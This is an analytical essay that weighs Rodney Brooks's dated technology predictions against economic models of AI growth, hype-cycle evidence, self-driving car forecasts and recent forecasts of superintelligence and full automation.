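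Some investors seem to be betting on large gains. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and should spend about twice that in 2026, and that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits rise to match. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The firms may be hoping for a gain of that size. Railway investors in the 1840s also had high hopes, and many lost their money even though the railways were useful.

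### Jones on weak links

Stanford growth economist Charles Jones takes the prospect of very capable AI seriously but expects the economic gains to come slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive. Most jobs include tasks that computers don't do, and these limit the overall gain in productivity. Jones compares them to weak links in a chain. A failed rubber seal, for example, was enough to destroy the highly advanced space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

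The mathematics resembles the formula for speeding up part of a research project. Economists use a number, σ, for how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, as flour and ovens are in a bakery. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, tasks that had accounted for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

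(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of the economy that becomes free and unlimited | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.5 | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 20 per cent | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 16 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 10,000 |

Jones uses the top row as an example. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer. The formula understates the gains somewhat, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. With σ at 0.5 and half the economy automated, this could quadruple output instead of doubling it. At σ = 1 or above, completely automating even a small part of the economy would be enough for unlimited output.

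Farming is good evidence that σ is below 1. American farms became enormously more productive over the last century, and people spent a smaller share of their income on food instead of eating vastly more of it. But σ may be higher over long periods than short ones, since firms can redesign a product to avoid a step that only people can do. Supermarkets did this when they let customers fetch their own groceries.

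Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a full model on this idea and fitted it to American history. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers on individual tasks, so productivity on a task grows faster once a machine takes it over. That margin is uncertain. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave 5 points on a slightly different measure.

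*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a model in which growth eventually explodes, but not soon. Output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040, and the explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Growth that slow would vindicate Brooks, and perhaps suggest that even fifty years is too short.

### The assumption that separates fast from slow

The same weak-links model can also produce fast growth. In Jones's fastest scenario, machines improve at everything as quickly as chips have, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even this is too slow, and expects at least 30 per cent by then because of earlier automation than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes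 a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through enough tasks fast enough.

So the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything. In the table above, with σ at 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and automating the next 40 per cent then multiplies it by five. Jones (2026) makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writing that faster growth requires removing "the vast majority of the weak links".

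The evidence doesn't fully support either side. AI has become very good at mathematics and programming faster than most people expected. But many of the weak links are physical, and robots still do little useful work outside fixed industrial tasks. Others are legal or social, such as the need for a licensed engineer's signature or a patient's wish to talk to a nurse. If robots and institutions catch up within ten years, growth should look something like Jones's fast scenario, but if they take fifty, it should be closer to what Brooks expects.

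### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a view close to Brooks's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal, and reject treating it as "a separate species". They distinguish between the invention of new methods, product development, adoption and the wider changes that follow, much as Brooks separates his time scales. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because organisations and institutions can only adapt so fast.

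Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Brooks, base little of their case for a delay on doubts about the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they insist that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They add that readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood that view. If institutions cause the delay, a new model's quality isn't evidence for or against their view. Wrong guesses about AI therefore don't undermine their argument, but only evidence about adoption and its effects can show whether it is wrong.

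In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed.

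Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently.

Here they disagree with Brooks, who links his fifty years to the length of a human life. Governments can shorten some delays by changing how they approve drugs. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, because stages of testing and review that normally happen one after another ran in parallel. Few other products will get that much money and attention. But some of the years that Brooks treats as a property of technology result from rules and habits, which people can change if they want the benefits badly enough.

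## Hype and the record of dated forecasts

Most of the predictions Brooks made in 2018 have held up, largely because he was predicting what would not happen soon. Two of his most important predictions about AI are doubtful. He ruled out a taxi service much like Waymo's until 2032, and he counts LLMs as the successor to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), although they are a form of it. Other forecasters have recently underestimated AI, most of all on test scores and mathematics, but they were about right on the economy.

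### Gartner's hype cycle

Brooks describes hype as rising and falling, but he doesn't say how long this takes or describe its shape in more detail. The best-known attempt to describe the shape is the hype cycle, a curve of people's expectations over time that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. A new technology attracts attention, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". If the technology survives, it slowly climbs to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary customers find it useful. Every year Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies on this curve, with estimates of how many years each needs to reach the plateau.

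Most technologies don't seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle reliably enough for investors to use it for timing. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records in a 2016 review of the model. They found inconsistencies in the reports and suggested studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming the whole cycle. The same year, the investor Michael Mullany went through two decades of Gartner's charts. Of more than 200 technologies, about 50 appeared only once, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as expected. In a similar exercise in 2024, The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

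The curve also combines people's excitement about a technology with its usefulness. Excitement usually rises and falls, while usefulness mostly rises, so a trough appears only if excitement falls faster than usefulness grows. In August 2025 Gartner put generative AI in the trough, and many managers were disappointed with their early projects. But hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots over the following year, so it would have been badly wrong to read "trough" as a forecast of decline.

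### AI agents, blockchain and Hyperloop

In the August essay, Brooks lists past enthusiasms, including expert systems, nanotechnology, IBM's Watson, blockchain and the metaverse. He remembers a trouser maker advertising the nanotechnology in its chinos. He says hype that something will change everything "only very rarely" comes true.

AI agents fit Brooks's description of sudden publicity. But by the time advertisements for them appeared on San Francisco's buses, companies were also using agents heavily, and at Anthropic agents were already writing most of the code. The advertisements themselves were little evidence of whether agents were useful.

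Blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central owner. Brooks says it is "pretty much gone", and that computers "are not heating up the world" by mining Bitcoin any more because data centres that train LLMs have taken their place. Public excitement faded, but the mining continued. A University of Cambridge group estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin was using about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in mid-2024, roughly as much as Norway. By the end of 2025, miners were doing well over 50% more calculations than in mid-2024, though on more efficient machines.

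Bitcoin mining can continue after the publicity fades because it depends on the price of a coin. Miners' computers compete to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes the winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins, which adds up to about 164,000 a year. The puzzle gets harder when more computers join, so extra machines don't produce extra coins. If a coin were worth $80,000 and miners spent 60 per cent of their income on electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, they would use about 158 terawatt-hours a year.

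The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, with AI accounting for only a minority of that. So in 2024, two years before Brooks wrote, Bitcoin probably used more electricity than AI, though AI may have overtaken it since. His claim holds up better for Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, which stopped mining in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent. Some Bitcoin miners have also converted their sites to AI.

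Hyperloop was a plan, published by Elon Musk in 2013, for passenger pods that would travel through tubes with most of the air pumped out. Virgin Hyperloop, the best-funded company to try it, carried two of its own staff along a 500-metre track in 2020 and closed at the end of 2023. Brooks's claim that every company formed to commercialise Hyperloop has shut down is doubtful. He made a similar claim on 1 January 2024, that no operating company was still working on it, but the Dutch company Hardt ran its first test in a new 420-metre tube that September. His prediction, however, was that no regular service would connect two cities before 2050, and a test in a short tube is little evidence against that.

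### Recognising hype before the outcome

Hype can be a sign that an idea matters, even if most hyped ideas disappoint. Suppose ten of 1,000 new ideas will turn out to be important, and the press gets excited about 20 of the 1,000, including five of the important ones. Fifteen of the hyped ideas will disappoint. But one in four will matter, compared with about one in 200 of the others, so a hyped idea is about fifty times as likely to be important. Brooks is right that most hype misleads people about what is coming, but that doesn't make a hyped technology less likely to be important than an obscure one.

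In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks (2025) offers some ways to spot a bad prediction. One common mistake is to judge a machine as one would judge a person. A person who answers medical questions brilliantly can probably examine a patient too, but a program that answers them just as well may be very bad at examining patients. When IBM's Watson beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, the company talked of a voice-operated assistant for doctors in as little as 18 months. Doctors and health executives asked Brooks whether medicine as they knew it was finished, and he told them it wasn't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. According to Brooks, hospitals now need more radiologists than ever, though many radiologists use deep learning.

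Brooks also asks whether a promised pace has any precedent. In his January 2026 scorecard, he quotes the head of a humanoid robot company who expects the machines to be in 10 per cent of American homes by 2030. Brooks says no technology has "ever come close to scaling at that rate". That is an exaggeration, since the share of American adults with a tablet computer rose from 3 per cent in 2010 to 34 per cent in 2013, according to Pew Research Center. But tablets used parts that phone makers were already buying by the million, and they don't injure people by falling over, as a humanoid robot could. The better objection to the forecast is that hardly anyone has shown a humanoid robot doing a day's housework.

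These checks are less useful for judging how far a technology can improve. In the January 2025 scorecard, Brooks mocked the belief that LLMs would keep getting better as companies made them bigger and gave them more data, writing that this was "probably not the case". Companies did also rely increasingly on other methods, but the models improved enormously over the next two years. Brooks's scepticism was more accurate about deployment than about research. In the same piece, he was right that mass replacement of office workers was not about to happen.

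Hype is also hard to profit from. The day before Brooks posted his 2018 predictions, Bitcoin opened at $12,897.70, a price he thought insane. He nearly predicted when it would fall to $200, but left that out because he knew nothing about pricing Bitcoin, which has since traded above $100,000.

### The 2018 predictions and their rules

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from the observation that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a first demonstration. His predictions covered self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that hype had led the public to think big changes were imminent, including frightening ones, such as the end of truck driving as a job, and welcome ones, such as a refuge on Mars.

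Most of the predictions have one of three labels. NET 2027 ("no earlier than") means something will not happen before 2027, and BY 2027 means it will have happened by then. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, which begins just after Brooks's 95th birthday. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date. Every 1 January, Brooks marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and he has promised to continue until 2050. He has not changed the original wording, so readers can check his verdicts against it.

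In 2025 he added a fourth verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but isn't what companies had promised.

In July 2026 Brooks scored most of his remaining near-term predictions early, seven in all, due between the end of 2026 and 2028. That left 19, none due before 2030 and five of them NIML. Some of the early scores were very safe. He had said electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and they were below 8.5 per cent in 2025. He was also confident that no company would run driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He assumed Waymo would finish 2026 in ten cities and would then have to expand fivefold in a year. By the end of October it was in 15. Adding another 35 by the end of 2027 is still unlikely, but the score looks less safe than it did in July, and he had no need to settle it 18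 months early.

### Hits and misses

The table includes some clear successes and failures along with the two disputed cases.

| Prediction made on 1 January 2018 | What happened | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US sales, NET 2027 | Under 8.5 per cent in 2025 | Correct |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later human use, NET 2026 | Nobody has sent any | Correct, but the date was far too optimistic |
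| An American rocket takes people into orbit, NET 2019, BY 2021 | SpaceX did it in 2020 | Correct |
| A second American company does the same, BY 2022 | Boeing did it in June 2024 | Too optimistic |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week, NET 2022, BY 2026 | Blue Origin paused its flights for two years in January 2026 | Correct on NET, too optimistic on BY |
| A chatbot with long-term memory in use, 2025 | Chatbots with limited memory | Too optimistic |
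| The "next big thing" beyond deep learning, NET 2023, BY 2027 | LLMs took off in 2023 | Correct |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major city, NET 2032 | Waymo's service in San Francisco | Hemming and hawing |

Brooks sometimes scores his own predictions strictly. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, so another scorer might have counted his chatbot prediction as correct. But he introduces both of his July predictions about spaceflight as correct, then admits a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic about the suborbital flights.

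A forecast can also be correct without showing where a technology is headed. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. This came true in January 2019, when MIT Technology Review ran a story suggesting that the era might be coming to an end, but the story was wrong.

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction fails only if the event happens early, so its difficulty depends on how likely that was. If an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who rules it out for ten years will be right 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10). At 10 per cent a year, the forecaster will be right only 35 per cent of the time. Brooks's NET dates therefore deserve most credit where well-informed people disagreed with them. For example, SpaceX was promising cargo on Mars by 2022, and electric car enthusiasts took great offence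 at his date of 2027.

Brooks gives no probabilities, so the forecasts he is nearly certain of count the same as his guesses. Probabilities would allow a fairer score. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0025 if it doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does, while one who gives it a 30 per cent chance scores 0.09 or 0.49. The more confident forecaster therefore does a little better if the event doesn't happen and much worse if it does.

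His BY dates are riskier, and he has done worse on them. Of the four for human spaceflight, two came true. He concluded in January 2026 that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Progress on reaching Mars, electric cars and robots for elderly care has been slower than even he expected. The main exceptions are Waymo's taxis and LLMs.

### Twenty dates for self-driving cars

For years Brooks has republished a list of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017 about when self-driving cars would arrive. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, the earliest in 2018. By January 2026 none had come true, even late. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, had expected fully autonomous cars by 2024. Brooks also counted eleven years in a row in which Elon Musk promised that Tesla would reach the same milestone within about a year.

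Brooks chose the list and applies a strict definition of self-driving. A more lenient judge might count these forecasts as met because some company now runs a driverless service, but most carmakers were promising their own cars, and several have given up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors closed Cruise in 2024.

The 18 failures are better evidence of one large mistake shared by the companies than of 18 separate ones, because the predictions weren't independent. The companies were all waiting for a solution to the same hard problem, they hired from the same small group of engineers, and no chief executive wanted to give a later date than a rival. If each prediction had had an independent one-in-five chance of success, all 18 would have failed less than 2 per cent of the time, but these links made that outcome more likely. The failures still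 support Brooks's main point, because the shared mistake was to treat an impressive demonstration as a nearly finished product.

### Waymo and the "next big thing"

Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer pick-up and drop-off at any location, "even in a restricted geographical area", before 2032. He wrote beside the prediction that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

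Brooks gives two reasons for not marking the prediction as wrong. Remote staff sometimes advise the cars, which he says nobody expected in 2018. He also says Waymo doesn't truly take riders anywhere they want to go, since it often drops him some way from his house.

The objection about drop-offs fits the wording of the prediction, because a taxi driver would stop at Brooks's door. The objection about remote staff fits less well, because he wrote "driverless" and a Waymo has no driver. In July 2026 he also agreed to accept remote operators for the prediction about 50 cities, saying that the world had "changed out from under me". The concession didn't threaten that prediction, because he expects Waymo to fall short anyway. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong or rely entirely on the drop-offs. He was probably about eight years too pessimistic, though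 the drop-offs count slightly in his favor.

In a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter argued that Brooks's standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it, and suspected that he would find a reason to object even if the cars needed help only once in 1,000 miles.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more general complaint about sceptics in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He describes a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss whatever AI has just done and say they will take notice only when it does the next thing. Brooks could reply that companies shift definitions too. "Flying car" used to mean a car that could fly, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters that can't drive. Both complaints are fair, and writing down in advance exactly what will count as success would address both.

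The other disputed prediction was that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks decided that this was LLMs, though a year earlier he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. His reasons for choosing LLMs, quoted in part in the blog post *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024), are that everyone came to regard them as the next big thing during 2023 and that the key paper, on the transformer, was already in print, as he had predicted. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be LLMs.

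He was indeed lucky, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before his forecast period began. Brooks counts from 2023 because that was when ChatGPT caught the public's attention. The phrase "beyond deep learning" is a larger problem, because LLMs are very large deep-learning systems. In January 2026 Brooks described them as the same kind of network with many more layers. In the August essay he also presents them as the latest stage of a single idea that took sixty years. He can't easily use LLMs both as proof that neural networks needed sixty years and as the technology that came after neural networks.

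His other 2018 predictions suggest that he had in mind something beyond deep learning. He expected more talk about the limits of deep learning, and investors who wanted more than another application of it. But deep learning had much further to go. He was right about the timing and right that the key idea was already in print, but wrong about the kind of idea it would be.

Brooks's forecasts have received little outside scoring, and nobody seems to have independently scored the whole list. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted LLMs as the next big thing and praised Brooks for fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time". A Hacker News reader suggested that he put his forecasts on a public platform such as Metaculus, where other people would decide whether they had come true.

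His five newer predictions, which cover 2026 to 2035, will be harder to score. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* says, for example, that the successful quantum computers will directly imitate physical systems instead of running general programs. Other predictions depend on words such as "pathetic", for robot hands, and "impactful", for new kinds of neural network. Brooks also expects that LLMs able to explain which data led to an answer will be "key" to good deployments. He gives the web links in Google's Gemini as an early example, but a link to a page the model has just looked up doesn't show which of its training data shaped the answer. More than a billion people already use chatbots that can't explain this. By his own criteria, whether this counts against him depends on how annoying, dangerous or stupid one finds those chatbots.

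### Forecasters who expected too little

Brooks usually compares himself with people who promised too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found mostly the opposite error. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and their error was slight.

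The table sorts some of Todd's figures by time scale. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Annualised revenue is a company's current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Brooks's time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 40 per cent at the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 | Research (gold rush phase) |
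| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 | Research |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Deployment |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent | Deployment |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet | Economy |

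The researchers' date of 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The question concerned problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

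Todd thinks many forecasts went wrong because people treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as tiny. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that doubling is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 per cent. A forecaster who adds two points a year will therefore predict far too little progress. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new.

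The revenue figure is weaker evidence of deployment than its size suggests. Unlike a test score, it shows that customers are paying, but $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and much of it comes from customers outside the United States. The share of work tasks is closer to what Brooks means by deployment. It exceeded the forecast by nearly half but was still below 6 per cent three years after ChatGPT came out.

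Todd published an article in March 2025 arguing that human-level AI was a real possibility by 2030, so he has a reason to find that AI is running ahead of schedule. He was also scoring some of his own forecasts, as Brooks does. But his forecasts were numbers, often with a range, so anybody can check them. Of his five formal forecasts, three had outcomes within his range and two were much too slow. The one figure he may have overestimated is the revenue of leading AI companies, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

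AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a very different impression. By August 2026 it had graded five of the 12 prominent public predictions it tracks, and four had failed. The failures were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The fifth, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025.

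The results fit Todd's table fairly well, though five predictions are a tiny sample and the site picks attention-getting ones, which tend to be extreme. The one successful prediction was about what AI could do in a test, and most of the failed ones were about how people would use it at work. Amodei's forecast also illustrates Todd's rule of thumb that what AI leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would reach 90 per cent in three to six months. Anthropic reported passing that figure in its own code in September 2026, eighteen months later. Most other companies are presumably still well short of it.

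### Superintelligence by 2030 or full automation in 2040

AI's rapid progress in mathematics has changed some people's minds. Patel (2026), a podcaster, says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or possibly as early as 2027. He reasons that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, that much of AI research can be checked this way, and that automated research would produce many years of progress in one.

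Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all office work, because current models can't learn on the job as people do. He expects automated research to supply the missing abilities. Brooks would say that forecasters who expect this are switching time scales without noticing, because they assume a fundamental new ability will arrive as quickly as the latest improvements. Patel answers that the researchers themselves will be different, because they will be AI systems. Neither can point to a precedent, because AI has never done a field's research on its own.

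The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, making it better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

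Even Erdil's forecast of full automation in 2040 is far earlier than Brooks's rule would allow. If AI's deployment at scale began with ChatGPT, AI should not reshape the economy until after 2072, more than three decades later. The forecast conflicts with the rule unless Erdil means only that machines will be able to do all the work by 2040 and that adoption will come later.

The passing of 2029 may not settle much between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Suppose a reader thinks their two estimates equally credible and takes Kokotajlo's as exactly 50 per cent. The probability of no explosion by then is 0.8 on Erdil's view and 0.5 on Kokotajlo's. If none has happened, the reader should raise the probability they give Erdil's view from 50 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent, which is only a modest change after more than two years of waiting.

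Smaller forecasts can be checked sooner. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry that fast would be a considerable advance on today's robots, but Brooks could accept it as a laboratory demonstration that is still years from becoming a product.
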